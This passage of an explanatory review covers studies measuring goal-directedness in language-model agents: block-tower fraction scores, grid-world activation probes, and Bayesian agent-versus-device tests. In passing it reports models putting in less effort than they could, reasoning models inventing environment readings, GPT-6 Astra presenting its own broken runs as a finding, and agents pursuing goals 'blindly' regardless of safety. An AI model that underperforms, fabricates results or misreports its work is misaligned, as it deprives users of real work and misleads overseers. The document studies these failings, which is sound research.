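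Something other than motivation could explain the OpenAI models' result. In the Execution subtask, the instructions state which towers to build, whereas in the full task the model has to follow a plan it wrote a few messages earlier. Developers train language models heavily to follow users' instructions, so a model could be better at that than at sticking to its own plans. That would be a weakness in an agent, but it would be odd to call it a lack of effort.

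### A similar order across tasks

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four composite tasks. The order could easily have varied between tasks, because language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. Everitt and colleagues infer from this consistency that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model that depends only somewhat on the task.

The four tasks are not fully independent, however. The Combined task contains the other three, and the same Height Estimation results go into the scores for both tasks that involve measuring. The researchers excluded models from the comparison on any task those models had failed to understand, so only Cognitive Effort has a ranking of all eight.

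The two cross-checks provide better evidence because they don't use the formula. In the first, a tower of 15 blocks collapses and the agent can give up or start again. Among the five non-Gemini models, those with higher fraction scores tended to get further, but the three Gemini models did not fit this pattern.

The second cross-check is the number of readings a model takes in the Height Estimation subtask. Ranking the models by this number gives the same order as ranking them by fraction score, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This agreement is more impressive because the formula alone would push the two measures in opposite directions. A model that takes more readings in the subtask estimates heights more accurately, which raises the estimate of what it could achieve in the full task and so, other things being equal, lowers its fraction score.

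The agreement depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. Some of the weaker models got stuck in loops of repeated measuring, and one run with a hundred readings can dominate a mean. Everitt and colleagues therefore used the median, which such runs barely affect. They report that the mean shows much less of a trend. The median is the sensible choice if the very long runs are loops, but it would also discount a few long runs in which a model was simply very thorough.

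### From "did not" to "would not"

Everitt and colleagues describe goal-directedness in terms of a model's willingness to use a capability. They observed that models did something well on its own but worse as part of a larger task, which could have several explanations besides unwillingness.

The most obvious other explanation for an apparent lack of goal-directedness is the length of the conversation. When the researchers tested this, the Gemini models often did the subtasks about as well in one long conversation as in separate ones. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in long conversations on the Combined task with four or more blocks and on Information Gathering with three blocks, although the Information Gathering results varied a lot. Part of that model's apparent lack of goal-directedness may just be trouble with long conversations. The test did not include the OpenAI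 and Anthropic models and covered only the two tasks that involve measuring, so it can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o lost their skill at building.

Besides changing the task's length, the test organised the task for the model. The researchers asked for the height of the first block, waited until the model considered itself finished, and then asked for the height of the second. In the composite task, the model had to decide for itself when a measurement was good enough and what to do next, while keeping track of the final goal. Coordinating subtasks seems to be a separate capability that no subtask measured, so a model that can do each subtask perfectly may still fail the composite task for reasons other than a lack of goal-directedness.

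One run by Gemini 1.5 Flash on the Combined task shows how hard it is to separate the causes. The model measured three blocks once each, at 6.04, 8.40 and 6.05 cm, and rounded these to 6, 8 and 6. It calculated a total of 20 cm, set a target of about 10 cm for each tower, and so planned to pair the 8 cm block with a 6 cm one. This would make the lower tower 6 cm high, whereas pairing the two short blocks would have made it 8 cm. After some disruptions, the model wrote that it would measure each block several times and average the results, but in the same message it chose to proceed with the numbers it had.

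The second decision looks like slacking, but the first could be either slacking or a failure of reasoning. There were only three ways to divide the blocks, and the instructions said that solving the task required assessing every possible configuration. The model may have been able to check all three easily but not bothered, or it may have been confused about what it was trying to maximise. The fraction score can't distinguish these explanations in a single run. Over many runs, it can only compare how often the model makes such mistakes with how often it makes them in the subtasks.

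The experiment with prompts is more direct evidence about motivation. Everitt and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the Information Gathering task and told it either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The encouraging prompt improved its towers and the discouraging one made them worse, especially with five blocks. Neither prompt contains information about blocks or measuring, so the model must have had some ability it wasn't using, and a lack of skill can't easily explain the whole shortfall.

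According to Everitt and colleagues, even with encouragement the model performed far below the level that full use of its capabilities would have given. This seems to conflict with their statement that the same model scored too close to the full score on this task for them to be sure that it fell short. The remaining gap could mean that the model still doesn't make a full effort when encouraged, or that it has a limit that encouragement can't change. The discouraging prompt is also ambiguous. Saying that the answer doesn't matter changes what the user seems to want, so a model that puts in less work may be complying. Everitt and colleagues tried these prompts on only one model and one task, so we don't know whether a model with a low score, which has more room to improve, would respond more strongly.

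If a model stops measuring because it was trained to prefer brevity, "would not" is accurate, but the reason is that it doesn't prefer tall towers to short conversations strongly enough. The existing instructions neither limit nor penalize measurements. A test could deduct, for example, one point per reading and award ten points per centimetre of tower, then check whether the agent stops when further readings would lose more points than the extra height would gain. An agent that still stopped much too early under this scoring would be following some preference that the task had not given it. Without such a test, the transcripts look the same whether the model has a trained preference for brevity or a general lack of drive.

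Finally, the results exclude unfinished runs. These were more common among the smaller models, so those models' published scores may be too high.

Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. These models often made up the environment's replies, writing down a reading for a block instead of issuing the command and waiting for the result. This made systematic evaluation difficult, so the researchers left them out. Inventing readings might be an extreme way of skipping the work, or it might only show that the models were unused to working in turns. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning models, which one would expect to put in the most thought.

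### Newer models

These eight models are now old, and nobody appears to have published fraction scores for 2026 models. The closest follow-up is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which also raises the concern that consistent failure may reflect limited capability. The researchers gave their agent standard capability tests before varying its environment and goals, and also examined its internal activity.

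*Just Do It!?* (2025) measured a different failing in somewhat newer models, which were tested as agents that operate a computer. The failing is "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether doing so is feasible, safe or reliable. The paper reports, as percentages, how often each model showed an intention to pursue a goal blindly and how often it carried out that intention. Lower is better for both.

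| Model | Blind intention | Carried through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |

Blind intention averaged 80.8% across all models. The two small models at the bottom of the table did the least damage, but *Just Do It!?* attributes this to their limited capability, since they intended to press on more often than the Claude models did. GPT-5 scored high on both measures, with at least 84.4% for intention and at least 45.5% for completion. Like the fraction score, these two measures separate what an agent tries to do from what it manages to do.

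These results are compatible with the finding that models slack off, because an agent can be careless both about how well it does a job and about whether it should do the job at all. An agent that measures each block once and builds anyway is somewhat like one that sees that an instruction makes no sense and carries it out anyway. A high fraction score might then go with less blindness, because both require an agent to stop and check. Nobody has tested this by giving the same models both sets of tasks.

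The most relevant evidence on the newest models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in November. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index. Some of the shortfall could be slacking of the kind Everitt and colleagues found, where a model reads each block once and starts to build.

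But the study wasn't designed to separate effort from ability. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the scoring when it describes an earlier round, in October. Graders check a model's work against a list of what they would expect from a human employee, and the score is the percentage of the list it satisfies. The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In the fraction score's terms, this compares the model's actual return with a human standard, without estimating what the model itself could have done. A model that tried its hardest and a much more capable one that made little effort could therefore both get 65%.

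In one failure from that round, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This failure alone doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra never looked at the empty runs, which would be a lapse of effort, or looked at them and didn't understand what had gone wrong. To find out, one could show it a batch of empty runs with the settings and ask only why there are no answers. If it usually named the limit, then it had the skill and failed to use it in the larger task. Everitt and colleagues used the same method with Height Estimation, but here one would have to repeat it for every skill that a piece of research involves and then work out how the skills combine.

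A model that settles for its first attempt isn't necessarily less committed to its task. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. An agent that has learned from such tasks that its first try is good enough may wrongly apply that lesson to research.

The amount of work an agent does is not a measure of its effort either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and their best result was 15% of the human technique's improvement. An agent that spends that much has not given up early, but it might have spent the money on variations of its first idea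 when it was capable of thinking of a better one. Neither the amount spent nor the final result would show whether this had happened.

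## Comparing a grid-world agent's actions with its internal representations

An agent can also fail because it is mistaken about its situation. A traveller who wants to catch a train will still miss it if she runs to the wrong platform. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and eight colleagues, distinguishes three causes of failure: having the wrong objective, misunderstanding the situation, and being unable to work out the right actions. These can produce very similar behaviour, so the researchers also examined the model's internal activity.

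Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI that anyone can download, as their agent. They told it to move through a square grid of walls and open cells to a goal cell in as few steps as possible. Before each step, the agent received the whole grid as text, reasoned about it and chose up, down, left or right. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide and had six densities of wall, from an open room (density 0) to a maze without loops (density 1). They generated 10 random grids for each of the 30 combinations of width and density and ran the agent 10 times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. A run ended early if the agent took one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route.

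The researchers had first tried grids that the agent could see only in part. The model backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, showed most of these faults. They couldn't tell whether such behaviour came from a lack of skill or of goal-directedness, so they made the whole grid visible.

### Distance from the best policy

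A search algorithm can find every best move on a fully visible grid, so one can score an agent by how far it departs from an optimal policy. Arghal and colleagues mainly used three scores:

- *Action accuracy* is the share of the agent's moves that lie on a shortest route to the goal.
- *Entropy* measures how much the agent's choice varies when it comes to the same cell again. It is 0 if the agent always makes the same move, and 2 bits if it makes all four moves equally often.
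- *Jensen–Shannon divergence* measures the difference between the agent's move probabilities in a cell, *p*, and those of the optimal policy, *q*. If *m* is the average of the two, the divergence is ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*), summed over the four moves. It is 0 if *p* and *q* are identical and 1 if they have no move in common.

The researchers estimated *p* by counting the agent's moves over all its runs on a grid. The model's own probabilities would not have been useful, because by the end of its reasoning the model assigns nearly all the probability to one move.

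Suppose the agent comes to the same cell ten times:

| Agent's moves | Best moves | Accuracy | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 8 times, left twice | Up | 80% | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Left 10 times | Up | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Up 5 times, right 5 times | Up or right | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Up 10 times | Up or right | 100% | 0 | 0.31 |

The last row shows a flaw in the divergence. The optimal policy here chooses evenly among equally good moves, so an agent that always picks the same one gets 0.31, nearly three times the divergence of an agent that makes a wrong move one time in five. If an agent crosses a cell with two best moves only once, the divergence for that cell is also at least 0.31.

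Accuracy doesn't have this problem, but its chance level varies. If the goal is up and to the right in an open room, two of the four moves are correct and random choice gets 50%. In a maze without loops, only one move is correct and random choice gets 25%. All three scores also compare the agent with perfect play, so unlike the fraction score, they don't adjust for capability.

Accuracy fell as the grids became larger or denser, while entropy and divergence rose. In the data that the researchers later compared with the model's internal activity, accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes. Correcting for chance would make the second decline steeper, since 66.6% is 55% of the way from the chance level of 25% to 100%. Accuracy also fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. With size and density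 held constant, distance had a large effect only on the two largest grid sizes.

We would expect this behavior from an agent of limited skill that was trying to reach the goal. But harder grids also take more effort, so an agent that wasn't trying very hard might produce the same pattern.

The researchers then reflected, rotated and transposed the 300 grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't affect how hard a grid is, and none made a statistically significant difference to any score. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent responds to the task itself rather than to incidental features of particular grids.

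However, this test could hardly have detected a dependence on such features, because it was a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is sensitive to differences that lean in one direction. Suppose the agent was good at moving up and bad at moving down. In a random set of grids, the goal is above the start about as often as below it, so turning every grid upside down would make some grids easier for the agent and about as many harder, and the differences would cancel out. A better test would check whether the agent's score changes more between a grid and its mirror image than between two sets of runs on the same grid.

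### Keys that open nothing

Three more experiments added a key to the grid. In the first, the agent needed the key to open a locked door on the way to the goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs, with an accuracy of 98.7%. The second had a key but no door, and the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. In the third, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

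Only about 3% of the agent's moves in that experiment were non-optimal, so the 75% of them that went towards the key were about 2% of all its moves. Some of those would have approached the key by chance. The 67.3% is better evidence of an attraction, because an agent indifferent to keys should take each route about half the time. It is unclear whether the attraction did any harm. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 runs of each, that gap could easily be due to chance.

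The instructions may have encouraged the detours. The prompt for these experiments explains how keys and doors work, and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door. The model's training data would also have included descriptions of games, where keys are nearly always worth collecting. A score for the given goal would count a detour as weaker pursuit, but the agent may have misjudged what the goal required.

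### A blurred map

Arghal and colleagues trained activation probes to find out what information about the grid the model's internal activity contained. They recorded this activity at the last three tokens (small pieces of text) before the model began to reason and at the last three before it answered. A probe took the activity and the coordinates of one cell, and classified the cell as wall, open, agent, goal or outside the grid. The researchers call the resulting classifications of all the cells a cognitive map, a term the psychologist Edward Tolman used in his work on rats in mazes.

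A small neural-network probe classified roughly 70–75% of cells correctly, depending on grid size. The outer edge of a grid is always wall, so a probe can identify those cells from the grid's size and the coordinates alone. On an 11 × 11 grid, they make up 40 of the 121 cells.

The positions of the agent and the goal are more informative. The probe labelled the true goal cell as the goal 83–99% of the time, but it gave many nearby cells the same label. According to Arghal and colleagues' conference poster, only 7% of the cells it labelled as the goal on 15 × 15 grids were correct, which works out at about 12 goal labels per grid. The cell it rated most likely to be the goal was the true one 80% of the time on the smallest grids and 20% on the largest. For the agent's position, the figures were 83% and 40%. The errors were usually small. Even on the largest grids, the labelled cells were on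 average 2.3 steps from the true goal and 1.6 from the agent's true position.

A linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, classified 20–39% of cells correctly. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but a linear probe with these inputs would fail however the model encoded the map. It adds a contribution from the activity to one from the coordinates, so moving one cell to the right changes its scores by the same amount on every grid, and it can't put the goal in a different place on each grid. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, on smaller, partly hidden grids. They report that linear probes recovered the visible part of the map with very high accuracy.

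The probe shows that the model represents where the letter G is on the grid, which is different from representing the agent's goal. An agent told to avoid that cell would also have to represent its position. To show that the activity encodes what the agent is trying to do, researchers would have to keep the grid the same, change the instructions and see whether the probe's output changed.

Reasoning made the map harder to decode. On 11 × 11 grids, the probe correctly classified 75% of cells before reasoning and 60% after it. Its accuracy in locating the true goal cell fell from 83% to 56%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model's activity shifts from representing the general layout to choosing the next move.

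They tested this with another probe, which had to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same activity. It predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier predictions.

| Number of first moves predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 54% | 25% |
| 4 | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

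After reasoning, the next move became easier to read from the model's activity and later moves became harder, which fits the suggested shift. But random guessing, which gets 0.4% of four-move routes right, is a weak baseline. Agents often repeat a move several times in a row, so always guessing "up, up, up, up" would probably do much better. A probe can also predict moves correctly without a stored plan. If the activity shows that the goal is roughly up and to the right of the agent, the probe can guess that the agent will move in those directions.

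When the model has finished reasoning and is about to write down its move, information about that move must be available to it somewhere, probably in the reasoning it has just written. Yet the probe gets the move right only 54% of the time, so we can't conclude that a model lacks information just because a probe fails to find it.

### Mistakes that fit the decoded map

Suppose the goal is three cells to the right of the agent, but the map decoded from the model's activity puts it directly above. Moving up would be a mistake on the true grid but correct on the decoded map. An agent that moves up may be pursuing the goal well but be wrong about where it is.

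Arghal and colleagues measured *recovery*, the share of the agent's mistakes that would have been correct moves on its decoded map. At each step, they decoded the map from the agent's internal activity before reasoning, took the most probable cells for the agent and the goal, and calculated the best moves on that map.

| Wall density | Moves that were mistakes on the true grid | Mistakes that fit the decoded map |
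|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 11.1% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 15.6% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 33.4% | 37.4% |

Recovery averaged 58% across the five grid sizes. The researchers conclude that a substantial fraction of the failures come from an inaccurate or fuzzy picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

A decoded map might explain a single mistake as the agent makes it, whereas the fraction score needs many runs. The right fix also depends on the explanation, because telling an agent to try harder won't help if it is already trying hard to reach the wrong cell.

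The share of mistakes that had this cause is much less certain. Arghal and colleagues don't report how high recovery would be by chance. In open areas, about two of the four moves are best on any map, so a random mistake would fit an unrelated map about half the time. In a maze, an unrelated map could match a third of the mistakes, or more where the walls leave the agent only one wrong way to go. The 88.4% is well above chance, but it comes from grids where the agent made few mistakes. The 37.4% might be barely above chance, and it comes from the mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes.

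A more serious problem is that the agent's moves fitted the true grid better than the decoded map at every grid size. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of moves were correct on the true grid and 90.1% on the decoded map. If the agent were acting on the decoded map, we would expect the opposite.

Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were correct on the true grid for the smallest grids and 61.1% for the largest. In open rooms the agent never made a mistake, although 5.4% of its moves were wrong on the decoded map. In those cases it had better information than the map contained. Arghal and colleagues interpret the decline on larger and denser grids as growing uncertainty in the model's internal picture. But the high figures for easy grids suggest that the decoded map is an imperfect copy of what the model has registered, and that the errors come partly from the probe.

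The poster reports that the decoded maps explain more of the agent's behaviour when one considers the three, five or ten most probable positions for the agent and the goal, rather than only the most probable one for each. But this would happen for almost any behaviour, because nearly every move is best for some combination of ten possible starts and ten possible goals.

### Information that the model has but may not use

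Probes show that information is present in a model's activity. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues did this with pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. In each pair, the agent had moved correctly on both grids, but no single move was correct on both. The researchers copied activity from one run into the other to see whether the agent would switch moves.

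Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even when it was the layer and position from which the probe had read the map. Copying every layer at once always changed it, but copying all the activity at the grid's text is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. The researchers suggest that the information guiding the choice is spread across layers. The model may also just use the grid's text again as it reasons, in which case an earlier summary would matter little.

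Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, propose a similar account of how models keep to a goal, and they have the causal evidence that the grid-world study lacks. They gave a coding model a list of subtasks to program in order. They could usually identify the subtask the model was about to start by reading the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. When they transplanted these outputs into the model while it was working on an unfinished program in another programming language, it usually wrote code for the transplanted subtask. On their account, a model repeatedly works out its goal from the prompt and the progress so far, rather than carrying it forward from word to word.

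Other work suggests that an agent can also fail when it has the right information. Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to rank the four possible moves by how close each would bring the agent to the goal, given what it had seen so far. In 37.5% of situations, GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse move while the probe identified the best one. Both were wrong in only 0.2%. Nearly all of the model's mistakes therefore occurred when the probe could identify the best move from the model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues found a very different pattern with the same model.

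The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Luo and colleagues used 5 × 5 grids and showed the agent only the adjacent cells. They also trained their probe on the correct rankings, so the probe may have partly worked out the rankings itself by combining facts that the model had registered but never used to compare moves. Pushing the model's activity in the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the model's choices. Pushing it in a direction learned from how the activity changes when the values of the moves change worked better, and GPT-OSS-20B then reached the goal on 64 of 100 test maps instead of 58.

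Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, got a similar result without looking inside the models. They asked 18 systems to choose the next action in 19,663 situations, and separately asked factual questions about each situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly. Most of these systems choose from a list without reasoning, but the highest share was GPT-6.1's, which does reason. The questions didn't cover everything an agent needs to know, so some of these errors could come from a wrong belief about something else. Still, simple misreadings seem to explain only a minority of capable systems' mistakes.

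An agent that has the right information but acts against it is somewhat like the model in Everitt and colleagues' block world that noted it should measure each block again but started building instead. The agent may be only weakly committed to the goal, or its evaluation of the options may have too little influence on its choice. Neither a probe nor a factual question can distinguish these explanations.

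Low reasoning effort might also have contributed to the grid-world mistakes. Arghal and colleagues set GPT-OSS-20B's effort to low because it otherwise didn't finish reasoning on large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens. They also decoded its map before it had started reasoning, so the map is at most a first impression. One could test the same model at higher effort on grids small enough for it to finish. If the mistakes that fitted the decoded map disappeared, the model could have corrected its first impression with more reasoning, and a wrong belief would be only part of the explanation.

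## How probable it is that a system is an agent

The fraction score and the grid-world scores both measure a system against a goal that somebody gave it. But a system can move around without pursuing a goal. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns right whenever it hits a wall will sometimes end up at its charger, and it would be odd to score it on how directly it got there. Two other measures compare the hypothesis that a system has a goal with a rival explanation of the same behaviour.

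*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description. A *device* description states how a system responds to its inputs, such as "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". An *agent* description states what the system is trying to achieve, such as "keep the temperature close to the setting", and leaves us to work out which actions would achieve it. We can describe any system either way, but one description may be much simpler or more accurate than the other.

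Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than saying it wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. But for AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well just by reacting to the board without searching ahead, the goal is the simpler description. Listing the network's reactions would take a huge number of values, while "it wants to win" is short. A system can therefore count as an agent here without planning. A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple.

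### From two explanations to a probability

Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a probability. It combines how probable we thought each explanation was beforehand with how probable the observed behaviour would be if that explanation were true. Orseau and colleagues start from even odds, which gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose we watch a mouse for five rounds. The cheese is on the left three times and on the right twice, and the mouse goes to it every time. One explanation is that the mouse wants the cheese and goes to it nine times in ten. The other is that the mouse is a device that turns left nine times in ten, wherever the cheese is.

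- An agent would behave like this with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.590.
- A device would do so with probability 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.0073.
- The probability that the mouse is an agent is 0.590 ÷ (0.590 + 0.0073) = 0.988.

Only the two rounds with the cheese on the right provide evidence, because both explanations predict the same move in the other three. Each of those two rounds multiplies the odds that the mouse is an agent by nine. If we had first given the mouse a 10% chance of being an agent, we would now give it 90%.

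The probability that the system is an agent also depends on which devices we consider as alternatives. A device that turns towards the smell of cheese nine times in ten makes exactly the same predictions as the agent explanation, so if that were the alternative, the probability would stay at 50% however long we watched.

We usually don't know which goal a system might have, so Orseau and colleagues average over many goals for the agent hypothesis and many rules for the device hypothesis. The general version of their method gives simpler candidates more weight. A candidate that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit goal gets about a thousandth and a 30-bit goal about a billionth.

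They also allow for mistakes. An agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, they average over all its values from 0 to 1. If *m* out of *n* moves are mistakes, the average of (1 − ε)^(*n*−*m*) × ε^*m* is:

1 ÷ [(*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *m*)]

Here C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things out of *n*. Suppose a system makes ten moves, each with four options of which one is best. A perfect sequence gets a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09. A sequence with one mistake gets 1/110, which we divide by 3 because there were three wrong moves to choose from, giving about 0.003. Choosing at random would produce either sequence with a probability of about one in a million, so a system that makes an occasional mistake can still look like an agent.

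### Six paths on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They gave the four candidate goals, one for each balloon, equal weight, so the experiments didn't test the preference for simpler goals. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. This gives 24 possible situations and, with four moves available in each, about 280 trillion deterministic rules.

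In the table, an explanation's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the path. Lower scores are better, and each point of difference changes the odds between two explanations by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Turning at every wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
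| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The first five results match what most people would say. A simple reactive rule explains the path of the triangle that turns at walls, without assuming that it has any goal, such as avoiding them.

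An explanation can get a high probability without being a good one. For the random path, "device" gets 92%, but giving each of the 100 moves a probability of one in four would score 138.6, which is lower, and therefore better, than the score of either explanation. The method assumes that every path comes from an agent or a device, so the better of the two gets most of the probability even if both are poor.

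### Confidence and degree

The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, so at least 15 of its moves brought it no closer. The triangle that went to the magenta balloon apparently wasted none. Yet the odds that the triangle is an agent are about 98,000 to 1 for the wasteful path and only about 940 to 1 for the direct one, although both probabilities round to 1.00. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which outweighs the inefficiency of the route. The direct path is also fairly simple to describe as the behavior of a device, since a rule to keep going could produce much of it.

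A probability near 1 therefore expresses confidence that a system is an agent, not how strongly it pursues its goal. The difference is clearest when we watch one system for much longer than another. Suppose a half-hearted mouse gets the cheese in 300 out of 500 rounds. The odds that it goes to the cheese 60% of the time, rather than tossing a coin, are 1.2³⁰⁰ × 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 24,000 to 1. A keen mouse gets the cheese in all five rounds we watch. The odds that it goes to the cheese 90% of the time, rather than tossing a coin, are 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1. We are far surer that the half-hearted mouse is an agent, but only because we watched it for more rounds.

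The error rate ε is a better guide to how goal-directed a system is. It would be about 40% for the half-hearted mouse and much lower for the keen one, and watching for longer would make the estimate more precise without pushing it towards either extreme. For the triangle's random path, the best-fitting error rate was around 60%. But a high error rate could come from either clumsiness or indifference, which the fraction score is meant to separate by estimating capability.

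MacDermott and colleagues intended MEG to measure how goal-directed a system is, but they note that it too can be higher in larger decision problems, because these give more opportunity to see evidence of goal-directedness.

### The choice of candidates

The result depends heavily on what we count as an agent, as the path with a change of goal shows. The triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the path's negative log-probability under "agent" is 92.14, and the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. Orseau and colleagues instead let an agent change its goal at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). This lowers the negative log-probability to 30.30, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent.

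Allowing the goal to change is sensible, because people often change their minds. But the triangle makes the same moves in both calculations, so a near-certain result of this kind only means that one set of candidates fits those moves much better than another.

Simon McGregor, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, and two colleagues have since raised a more general problem. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of a goal and an environment. They construct an environment in which the system can no longer succeed once it does anything else. The triangle that turns at walls then counts as a perfect agent that believes it must turn at walls. The three call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge for the method of Orseau and colleagues. *Formalising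 the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether this approach can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

The theorem doesn't refute the method, because Orseau and colleagues fix the environment and give contrived goals little weight. A goal that lists every move the system must make is about as long as a description of the behaviour, so it has no advantage over a device description. But the method then depends heavily on how simplicity is measured. McGregor and colleagues say their framework can't yet identify which attributions are better or more natural.

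Another difficulty is that measuring simplicity by program length caps the odds that a system is an agent. A device program can copy any agent by including a general-purpose planner and the agent's goal, so it is longer than the agent description only by the length of the planner. If the planner took 20 bits, the odds on "agent" could never exceed 2²⁰, or about a million to one, however long we watched. In a programming language with planning built in, the planner would add almost no length, and the odds could barely rise above even.

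Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would penalise devices for planning. However, the method does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the length penalty on goals, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). This may give sensible answers, but it is an adjustment chosen to balance devices and agents.

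### A score from sampled policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that would work outside small grids. Instead of listing goals, they generate policies in different ways and ask which way would be more likely to produce the policy in question. They use three procedures:

- *Uniform policy sampling* picks an action at random for every state.
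- *Uniform reward sampling* gives every transition between states a random reward, then picks a policy that is optimal or nearly so for those rewards.
- *Uniform sparsity sampling* does the same but gives rewards to only some of the transitions, with almost nothing for the rest.

Xu and Rivera regard sparse rewards as a kind of simple goal, since one has to specify fewer of them. They also expect policies for sparse rewards to be more far-sighted, because a reward may be many steps away. The score for a policy π is a likelihood ratio, for example:

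G(π) = P(π | sparse rewards) ÷ P(π | random policies)

Calculating the two probabilities directly is impractical because there are too many possible reward functions. Xu and Rivera therefore train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two procedures. Let *a* be the probability that sparse-reward sampling produces π, and *b* the probability that random sampling does. If a coin toss decides which procedure to use, then the probability that π came from sparse rewards is:

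*p* = 0.5*a* ÷ (0.5*a* + 0.5*b*) = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

It follows that 1 − *p* = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*), so *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *a* ÷ *b*, which is the score. A classifier output of 0.8 gives a score of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and an output of 0.5 gives the neutral score of 1.

With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ possible policies, a little over a million. Random sampling produces any particular policy about once in a million tries. A score of 4 means that sparse-reward sampling produces it about four times in a million, not that the policy is four times as goal-directed as one with a score of 1.

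The score is also unstable when the procedures are easy to tell apart. A classifier output of 0.998 gives 499, while 0.999 gives 999, so an error of 0.001 can roughly double the score. Xu and Rivera suggest comparing sparse rewards with ordinary random rewards, then ordinary random rewards with random policies, and multiplying the two ratios. Ratios of 4 and 5 would give a score of 20.

### Learning to spot a policy that stays put

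Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random decision problems with 10 states and 4 actions. Every state had at least one self-loop, an action that left the system in the same state. They solved half of the problems to get optimal policies and assigned random policies to the other half. Then they trained classifiers to distinguish the two groups using various features of the policies.

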